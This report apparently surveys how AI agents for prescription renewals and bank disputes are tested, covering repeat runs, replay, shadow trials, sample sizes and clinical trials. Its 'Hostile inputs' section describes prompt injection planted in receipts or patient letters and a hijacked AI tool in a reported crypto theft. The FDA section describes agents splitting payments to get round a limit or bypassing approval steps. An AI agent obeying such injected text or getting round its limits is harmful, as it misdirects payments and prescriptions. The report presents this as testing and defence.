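Stronger models can be more consistent as well as more accurate. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed faults in computer systems, with three runs per case. With the weaker of two models, they solved 32% to 36% of the cases in only one or two of the three runs. With the stronger model, that share fell to 7% or 8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. One agent with the weaker model scored from 62% to 76% depending on the run, so a bank that tried two vendors' agents once each could easily choose the worse one.

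An agent can be consistently wrong, in which case running it more times would not help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents three times per task on analytical work that they sometimes had to stop or divert. On the tasks that required diverting the work, 11 of the agents never got all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of them.

A pass or fail mark can also hide differences between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record, and compared the orders instead of the scores. At a setting that allows more random variation, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and they differed between runs in every one. In 28 of those tasks, the differences included the coded value, the dose or the substance to be measured. In 22, the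 benchmark recorded the same failure every time, even though the agent had taken materially different actions.

At a setting with almost no randomness, the same model's orders differed between runs in 11 of 21 tasks, but never in clinical content. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters and failed most of the tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents a hospital would buy. The method is still worth copying. A clinic could run each test case ten times, count the passes, and compare the drug, dose and destination of every prescription.

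### The FDA's ten elements

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) proposes a wider set of tests, though it is a discussion paper and the agency stresses that it is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA would assess the finished device as configured for real use, not the underlying model alone, according to the law firm WSGR's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency calls these tests "benchmarking" but would also accept tests that a developer writes for a single product.

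Innolitics lists ten elements, and a developer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The right-hand column applies them to the blood pressure agent.

| Element | What testers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Prompt referral, without sending everyone to a doctor | A patient asking for tablets mentions chest pain |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests | A patient pleads for a higher dose |
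| Uncertainty | No false confidence about contested or outdated information | The agent finds two conflicting blood pressure readings |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions and special groups of patients | The patient is now pregnant, and the drug is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions and no hasty conclusions | The agent asks about painkillers bought without a prescription |
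| Working with numbers | Correct doses and units, and recognition of implausible values | A potassium result reads 45 instead of 4.5 |
| Communication | Clear language that doesn't pressure patients or encourage blind trust | The patient understands why the agent referred her |
| Robustness | Similar results when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input | Ten wordings of the same request lead to the same action |
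| Subgroups | Good performance across dialects, literacy levels and populations | A patient with limited English describes a side effect |
| Agent skills | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors and stopping for human approval | The interaction checker fails halfway through a renewal |

The last element applies only to agents. A tester would check whether the agent plans within its limits by giving it a goal that is easiest to reach by breaking a rule. The renewal agent can't change a dose, so the tester could see whether it cancels the old prescription and writes a new one at the dose the patient wants. A dispute agent with a $25 limit might pay a $100 claim in four $25 payments. Gemini 4 Argon has split a payment in a benchmark, although for a different reason and without harming the customer.

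Tool errors are most dangerous when the agent can't tell whether an action took effect. Suppose the payment system credits a customer but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that tries again will pay twice. The tester can cut the connection just after the credit goes through and check whether the agent looks at the account before retrying. The tester should also check whether the payment system refuses a second credit for the same claim, which would be safer still.

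A person has to approve any action the clinic or bank can't undo before the agent takes it. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on timing. For example, a pharmacy can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it. The tester should try to get past the approval step, for instance by telling the agent that a doctor has already approved a prescription renewal. If only an instruction to the agent prevents it from acting without approval, the test measures how often the model follows that instruction. If conventional code holds the prescription until a doctor signs, the tester can check the code directly.

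The FDA has not decided whether these tests are enough for agents. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether agents need additional evaluation because they act autonomously over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency proposes no separate framework for agents.

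### Hostile inputs

Ordinary test cases assume that nobody is trying to deceive the agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no dependable barrier between them, so it may obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. This attack is called prompt injection. On a receipt attached to a disputed payment, a fraudster might write that the bank has verified the claim and the agent should credit it now. In a clinic, the instruction could be in a patient's message or a scanned letter. The FDA's element on staying within scope includes prompt injection.

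An average error rate is a poor guide to this risk because attackers choose their inputs, can keep trying, and need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 200 chance of working, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it or sell it.

Attackers can also hijack an AI tool as part of a larger operation. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security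 executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, testing the tool would have covered only one part of the attack, but Binance had added that part itself.

To test for prompt injection, a bank can plant hostile text everywhere an outsider can write, such as claim forms, attachments and merchant names, and compare the agent's actions with those in a clean copy of the case. The bank can also test how much damage a hijacked agent could do. In this test, the tester assumes an attacker already controls the model and uses the agent's tools directly to do as much damage as possible. If the dispute agent can credit only the account on an open claim, and the payment system caps the daily total of those credits, the bank knows the most it could lose through them in a day. The second test is probably more valuable,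 because its result doesn't depend on the tester guessing the attacker's wording.

### What these tests leave unknown

Running the same cases repeatedly can make a small test look large. MedAgentBench has a similar problem because it fills ten templates with different patients. If an agent runs 50 cases 20 times each and never fails, the 1,000 results seem to put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But if the agent tends to get the same result every time it runs a given case, the test effectively has 50 independent results, and the limit is nearer 6%.

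The people around the agent are also hard to test in a simulation. A tester can confirm that the agent stops for approval, but not that a doctor with 60 approvals waiting will read each one properly. A simulation cannot show whether patients keep their blood pressure under control or customers get their money back sooner.

Invented cases are also limited to what the testers thought of. They might include a missing kidney test and a duplicate credit, but leave out the patient whose results arrive as a photograph of a letter, or the customer who disputes the same payment through two branches. Even when the testers include every important kind of case, they have to guess how common each one is. An agent that fails on 20% of records with a missing test makes 2 such errors per 1,000 renewals if 1% of records lack the test, and 60 if 30% do. The clinic can measure how often the test is missing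 from its own past renewals.

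## Replaying past cases and running in shadow

A clinic can also use its past renewals as test cases. In a replay, it gives the agent old requests, with the records as they stood at the time, and checks what the agent would have done. In shadow running, which hospitals usually call a silent trial, the agent works on today's requests while staff handle them as usual. Its outputs go into a log that nobody treating the patient can see. Both methods use real cases, including their missing tests and scanned letters, without letting the agent affect anyone.

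### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned the value of such tests from much simpler software. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not only 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported much better performance than the study found.

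Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a definition that means little to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well on old records by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

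Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with the first version running silently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new version scored the patient with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alarms were correct. The alarm threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or face far more false alarms.

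The new version's alarms reached clinicians, which could have skewed the result. A case counted as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm could prompt a doctor to order both. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, but a silent trial would have avoided it.

### Setting up a replay

The clinic should choose the cases before it sees any results. For the prescription agent, it could take every request to renew blood pressure tablets over six months that falls within the intended use, including those that staff refused. Excluding cases can make the software look better than it is. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, even though hospitals still have to treat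 those patients.

The clinic should add a second set, made up of rare, dangerous cases, such as every patient in the past five years whose potassium was too high at renewal. It should report the results for this set separately, because the mix of cases is not typical.

Next, the clinic restores each record to its state at the time of the request, because later entries could reveal the answer. For example, a note from the following week might say that a doctor stopped the tablets. The agent's lookups return the stored data, and its prescriptions go to a log.

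Two doctors then decide each case from the same record, without seeing what the agent or the original clinician did, and a third settles disagreements. The clinic defines serious errors in advance, such as renewing the wrong drug or dose, renewing despite pregnancy or a dangerous potassium level, and failing to refer a patient with chest pain. An unnecessary referral is usually a lesser error, unless the patient would run out of tablets while waiting.

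For the dispute agent, the bank should choose claims that it closed several months ago, so that merchants have had time to respond and any further fraud on the card has shown up. The agent sees only what the bank had on the first day. Fraud investigators first use that same information to judge the agent's decision, without knowing who made the decision, and then use the later evidence to decide whether the claim was valid. A reasonable credit on a claim that later proves false is a cost of the bank's policy. Crediting the wrong account, paying twice or leaving an honest customer's claim unresolved past the legal deadline is a serious error.

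When an agent talks to customers, a replay needs a stand-in for the customer, because old records may not contain answers to the agent's questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British bank NatWest tested an agent that sorts reports into fraud, scams and disputes. The test ran about 3,000 cases with simulated customers built from phone transcripts and transaction records. Classification accuracy was between 20.0% and 30.6% higher than with the bank's old phone menu, depending on the language model. When the bank's own specialists talked to the agent, the gain was 16.0%. The simulated customers may have been easier to deal with than people, though the paper doesn't establish that. It also reports accuracy only relative to the old system, so readers can't tell how often the agent was wrong.

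A replay is also relevant only to the extent that its cases resemble the work the agent will do. Doctronic's application to Utah cited a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's scientists wrote the study, which tested diagnosis, but the pilot is for renewing prescriptions. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the physician Eric Bressman argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service started.

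The main advantage of a replay is that a clinic or bank can easily repeat it. Payzun and colleagues recommend retesting a financial system on previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios whenever its owner changes the model, instructions or tools.

### Running in shadow

In a shadow run, the clinic keeps the agent on one version and gives it access to live records, but disconnects it from the pharmacy. The agent receives each request at the same time as the clinician, who decides without seeing the agent's output. The clinic can then apply the same blinded review and definition of a serious error as in the replay.

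Live running exposes problems that an archive can hide. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent trials in pathology, lists data availability, the reliability of the whole system and whether its results arrive in time to be useful. For example, a kidney test result may be archived under the date of the blood sample even though it arrived two days later. In a live run, the agent would not have the result during those two days.

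The clinic also needs a rule for emergencies. If the agent flags a dangerous potassium level that a clinician has missed, leaving the warning in a log would be hard to defend. A doctor outside the treating team could check urgent flags every day and record each intervention, though the trial would then not be fully silent, because some of the agent's warnings would affect care.

At the bank, the dispute agent reads each claim as it arrives and logs the credit it would have made, while an analyst handles the case. The bank compares their decisions only after the analyst has decided. Because the agent's credits never reach the payment system, the shadow run can't show whether the agent would pay twice after a lost confirmation. Testing that still requires a copy of the payment system.

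Published silent trials are fairly rare, and most provide weak evidence on whether an AI system's outputs match the clinical facts on site. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported accuracy figures, but far fewer checked the outputs against those facts. There were no formal guidelines for silent trials, although the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is developing some.

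Few such trials have tested language models. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore consulted a chatbot about patients awaiting surgery only after finalising their own decisions. They then recorded whether its advice matched the attending physician's. Because staff decided first, the chatbot could not influence their decisions. However, they chose which questions to ask, so the trial did not test the chatbot on every patient.

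Banks have apparently published no results from shadow runs of comparable agents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses, so the lack of published results may be due to secrecy as much as to a lack of trials.

Utah's first phase resembles a shadow run but lacks blinding, because physicians see the agent's recommendation before they decide. The American College of Physicians (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The physicians' 91% agreement with the agent's recommended renewals would be stronger evidence if they had decided before seeing the recommendations.

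### Whose decision counts as correct

Counting how often the agent does what staff did is the easiest way to score a replay, but it rewards the agent for repeating staff's mistakes. If staff were wrong in 5% of past cases, an agent that decided every case correctly would score 95%, and one that copied every staff decision would score 100%. Bank of America's fraud filter wrongly froze accounts and cut people off from unemployment benefits. A replay that treated those freezes as correct would have given an agent credit for repeating them.

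Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for blocked kidneys on ultrasound scans. A kidney counted as blocked if the patient had surgery. As the paper acknowledges, whether a patient has surgery depends on surgeons' judgment, patients' preferences and changing guidelines, so the model was to some extent predicting what surgeons do.

One alternative is to judge people and software by the same written rules. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* replayed 493 hospital admissions and checked the model's and the doctors' prescriptions against rules for responsible antibiotic use. The model's followed the rules more closely. According to the paper, this is not evidence of better or safer care, since a doctor may have had a good reason to depart from a rule.

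Experts' disagreements with each other and with the agent also need to be graded by the harm they could cause. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians agree with Doctronic's system as often as with each other, which is encouraging, but equal rates of disagreement can carry different risks. Two physicians might disagree in nine cases out of 100 over whether an eight-month-old test is recent enough, while an agent disagrees with physicians equally often but in one of those cases renews a drug that is unsafe for a pregnant patient. Doctronic has graded its disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and the Utah Office of AI Policy reports grades from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An independent panel should do that grading.

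### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the clinic needs enough cases for that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

If no serious errors occur in *n* cases, the true rate of serious errors, *p*, is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

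| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 12 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 2.4 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Under Utah's draft agreement, physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go out and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Even if they found no serious errors in any of the 1,250 cases, the agent could still be making one in about every 400 renewals.

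Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 cases requires 3,000 cases in which reviewers find none. A clinic with 40 eligible requests a day would need 75 working days to collect them. If the claim covers only renewals the agent would send, referrals don't count, so at Doctronic's 72% rate of recommended renewals, the clinic would need about 4,170 requests. If reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, the required number of clean cases rises from 3,000 to 3,750.

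A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a serious error. If the clinic plans from the start to allow one such error, it needs about 4,740 cases to support the same claim.

A test with no errors overall can also miss a high error rate in a small, high-risk group. If 1% of patients have high potassium, 3,000 ordinary cases include only 30 of them, and 30 results without an error can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10% in that group. The replay's extra set of dangerous cases may therefore be more useful than another month of shadow running. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper lists both designs but doesn't specify sample sizes.

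### Parallel runs and backtesting

Banks have long used a similar method called a parallel run. They put the same live transactions through the old and new systems, investigate the differences, and keep relying on the old system until the new one has proved reliable. The capital rules that US regulators adopted in 2007 required the largest banks to calculate their capital both under the existing rules and with their own models for at least four consecutive quarters before relying on those models. When the dispute agent runs in shadow, the analysts take the place of the old system.

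Backtesting is the financial version of replay. A bank can use it to check forecasts, as in the Basel test of trading losses, or to work out what a trading strategy would have earned at past prices. Repeated backtesting risks overfitting, because some of the versions tested do well by luck. If a bank tries 20 versions of its dispute agent on the same 200 old claims, and each has a true success rate of 95%, the best will typically score about 98%. The bank should therefore set some cases aside for a single final test.

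A backtest of a trading strategy also assumes that the trades would not have changed the prices. That is reasonable for an order of 100 shares, but an order for a million would have pushed the price up, and the recorded prices don't reflect that increase.

### When the agent's path leaves the record

An agent can have the large trader's problem at every step. Suppose it asks a patient about ibuprofen, but the nurse who handled the original request didn't. The record doesn't contain the patient's answer, so the tester has to stop the replay or make up an answer. If each step has a 90% chance of needing only recorded information, the tester can replay only about 35% of ten-step cases to the end. Those will tend to be the cases in which the agent acted most like the staff.

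The outcomes are missing in the same way:

| | Clinician renewed | Clinician referred |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would renew | Outcome known | Nobody knows what renewal would have led to |
| Agent would refer | Nobody knows what referral would have led to | Outcome known |

Records of past cases show the result of the agent's choice only where it matches the choice that was actually made. In Utah, physicians wanted more information, including laboratory results, before approving some prescription renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the agent had sent those renewals without a physician's approval, perhaps nobody would have ordered the tests.

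Shadow running has the same limit, even though the cases are live. Suppose the dispute agent would credit a customer on Monday, but the analyst asks the merchant for evidence and receives a signed receipt on Friday. That receipt might never have arrived if the agent's decision had been followed. The bank can fairly score the agent's decision on Monday, but the agent's decisions after Friday are based on a file that the analyst's request has changed.

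Statistical methods can recover some of the missing outcomes. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one way of making decisions to estimate the results of another. In a simple version, the researcher keeps the cases in which the clinician did what the agent would have done, and gives more weight to those where clinicians rarely did so:

estimated harm rate = (1 ÷ *n*) × the sum, over matching cases, of harm ÷ the probability that the clinician took that action

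Here *n* is the total number of cases, and harm is 1 if the patient was harmed and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 similar patients had kidney tests that were slightly out of date. Clinicians renewed the tablets for 40 of them, and the agent would have done so for all 200. Each of the 40 therefore represents five patients. If two of the 40 came to harm, the estimate is ten in 200, or 5%.

But the clinicians may have chosen the 40 who looked healthiest, for reasons they never wrote down, in which case the true figure would be higher. If they had renewed for nobody, the records could not provide an estimate. Matching records are even scarcer for long tasks. If clinicians made the same choice as the agent half the time at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,000 would match the agent's whole path.

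People may also change their behaviour once an agent acts. Fraudsters who discover that a bank automatically credits claims under $25 could file thousands of them, and records from the years when analysts read every claim would not include that response. The bank can find out whether this happens only by letting the agent pay some real claims in a prospective trial with a limit on losses.

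## Prospective studies and trials

Finding out whether an AI system leaves patients or customers better off requires letting it affect real cases and recording the results. The most convincing method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI and who gets the usual service, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the AI or from luck. A clinic that introduced a renewal agent in March and saw lower blood pressure in July could not tell how much of the fall was due to the agent, because blood pressure tends to drop in warm weather.

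Reports of these studies often fail to distinguish between the quality of decisions, the process (time, cost and how many people finish) and the benefit or harm to the person. An agent could correctly renew prescriptions in two minutes for patients who would have got the same tablets from their clinic the next day, which would improve the process without improving anyone's health. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes why researchers often settle for measures other than health outcomes. They can attribute a better clinical note to a language model fairly easily, but deaths, which matter more, have many other causes.

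### An adviser in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its assistant, AI Consult, reads what the clinician types into the patient's record and automatically comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The clinician can ignore these comments.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied an AI decision support tool across nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, published the study jointly with Penda. These results measure clinicians' decisions, which do not fully determine whether patients recover.

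In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician can't unlearn the tool's advice between one patient and the next. Experts then judged which of the 9,691 enrolled patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

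Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish an effect. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The adjustment is reasonable, but it reversed the direction of the result, which is a reason for some caution.

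In a review of 2,000 records, clinicians with the tool had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan than those without it. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

Better plans may have made little difference because most patients had fevers or infections, many of which clear up by themselves. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda already audits its clinicians, which leaves less room for improvement. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm, and detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

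### Advice to the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each person had to name possible conditions and choose where to seek care. Participants were randomly assigned to get help from one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

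When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without the models, and they were no better than that group at choosing where to seek care.

The conversations help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important symptoms. The models still raised a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their answers. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

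Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated ones. The models scored better with the simulated participants, and the results only weakly matched those from real people. A bank that tests its dispute agent on simulated customers, as NatWest did, could therefore overestimate how well the agent will work with real ones. But nobody in the study was ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more carefully. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

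*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a Google trial, recruited people with real upcoming appointments. It compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with one that led patients through a set routine covering background, what to expect, and which questions to ask. Afterwards, 73.8% of patients who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the other. Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the others.

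Both chatbots used the same model, so the instructions produced the difference, which is another reason to test the whole configuration. Dropout weakens the trial, because Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people but analysed conversations from only 802, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. Patients' ratings also had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a hospital can't substitute satisfaction scores for clinical review, or the reverse. The trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

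### Software that sets a dose

In the trials in Nairobi, Britain and the United States, the software only gave advice or information. Other recent randomised trials also concern chatbots, including those reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). An earlier, small trial at Stanford, which led to the insulin assistant UpDoc, tested software that changed treatment without approval for each change.

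In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chose each person's starting dose, target glucose level and rules for changing the dose. Half the patients reported their readings every day to a smart speaker, which told them how much insulin to take. The others adjusted their doses with their clinician as usual.

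Patients with the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. In the other group, fewer than half had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 81% of the speaker group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the other group. This is likely because the software changed doses about seven times per patient, while clinicians changed them fewer than two times.

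This trial provides evidence of real benefit but little evidence about rare harm. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with only 16 people using the software, the true rate over eight weeks could have been as high as 17%. The speaker also contained no language model. Fixed rules calculated every dose, so the trial supports frequent adjustment under a doctor's protocol, not the judgment of an AI agent.

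The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company compared UpDoc to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing product. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The FDA based the clearance on usability tests with patients and clinicians and on documents about how the company had designed and tested the software.

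That is a defensible basis for UpDoc's dosing algorithm, which is fixed, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. But the language model can still make mistakes in its conversation with the patient. If it records a spoken reading of 115 as 150, even a perfect algorithm will calculate from the wrong number. The FDA's public summary gives no rate for such mistakes. The consultancy Innolitics likewise concludes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that the record supports a narrower claim than the one in UpDoc's launch publicity.

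More sophisticated dosing software isn't always better. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of software that learned from each patient's past doses. Among the 33 people with type 1 diabetes in the analysis, it controlled glucose no better than a calculator that didn't learn. Patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime dose suggestions, compared with 93.5% of the calculator's, so mistrust may have reduced the benefit of learning from past doses.

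### Utah's pilot as a study

Doctronic's pilot in Utah comes closest to a field study of a language-model agent that takes actions. Seven months after launch, however, it was still in its first phase, in which physicians approved every prescription renewal. The pilot's best-known figure measures the agent's decisions. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended.

Most of the other planned measures concern the process. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's draft agreement, Doctronic will measure how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician and, in the last phase, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. The agreement sets no pass marks for these measures. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, and it plans a yearly review of clinical outcomes, but a patient whose potassium rises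 dangerously may go to hospital without telling the company.

The pilot also has no comparison group, so even a complete count of harms would not show whether patients would have done better or worse renewing through their clinic. This matters because the case for the service is that it will help people stay on their medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem.

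Utah could test that claim cheaply by offering the agent to a random half of eligible volunteers and using pharmacy records to compare how many days each group went without tablets. Hospital records would show some of the harms, and they may be easier to get now that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

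The dispute over the pilot is partly about which phase is being judged. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to halt it, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that a physician was reviewing every refill, and described each of its agreements as "a controlled test". "Controlled" here means that the state limits the test, not that it has a control group. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in later phases. The state's answer works well for the first phase but doesn't address this objection to the later ones.

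For the second phase, the draft agreement has physicians check the renewals of all 1,000 patients, but Doctronic has since described a 10% sample. If reviewers found no serious errors, they could put the rate of such errors below about 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 checks, but only below about 30 in 1,000 after 100. Utah should settle which plan applies before the phase begins, especially as it has about 40 more pilot proposals to consider. Its slides for the medical board list evidence from "structured, monitored trials" as one possible basis for long-term regulation.

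| Study | What the software did | Quality of decisions | Process | Benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Advised clinicians | Better notes and treatment plans | Same median consultation time | No clear change in treatment failure |
| Bean and colleagues | Advised the public | Worse at naming conditions, no better at choosing care | No data | No data, since nobody was ill |
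| Tan and colleagues | Helped patients prepare for a visit | More comprehensive conversations | More patients felt prepared | No data |
| Nayak and colleagues | Set insulin doses under a clinician's rules, without a language model | No separate data | Right dose after 15 days instead of more than 56 | Better glucose control, but too few people to detect rare harm |
| Utah's Doctronic pilot | Recommended renewals for a physician to approve | 91% agreement on recommended renewals | Mostly due in later phases | No serious incidents reported after three months, and no comparison group |

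No trial in the table tested a language-model agent that changed a patient's treatment without approval.

### How much human review catches

Hospitals and banks often rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes, but they rarely measure what share of the mistakes that person catches. Suppose a renewal agent proposes 20 harmful renewals per 1,000 requests. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 4 get through, but if reviewers catch only 30%, 14 get through.

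People can make mistakes by trusting a computer too much. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from about 82% to about 45%.

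People can also trust AI advice too little. In the Nairobi trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert. They considered 92% of its advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts judged 716 of their responses (72%) unjustified. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from people who had followed the advice at least in part. Apparently they often followed some of it but left out something important.

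The order of events may explain part of the contrast. The Nairobi clinicians had already started on a plan when the alert arrived, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. Utah's physicians are more like the radiologists because they also see the recommendation first. When the first physician there asked for more information, a second usually sided with the agent. The first may have been too cautious, or the second may have deferred to the agent, and agreement rates can't show which.

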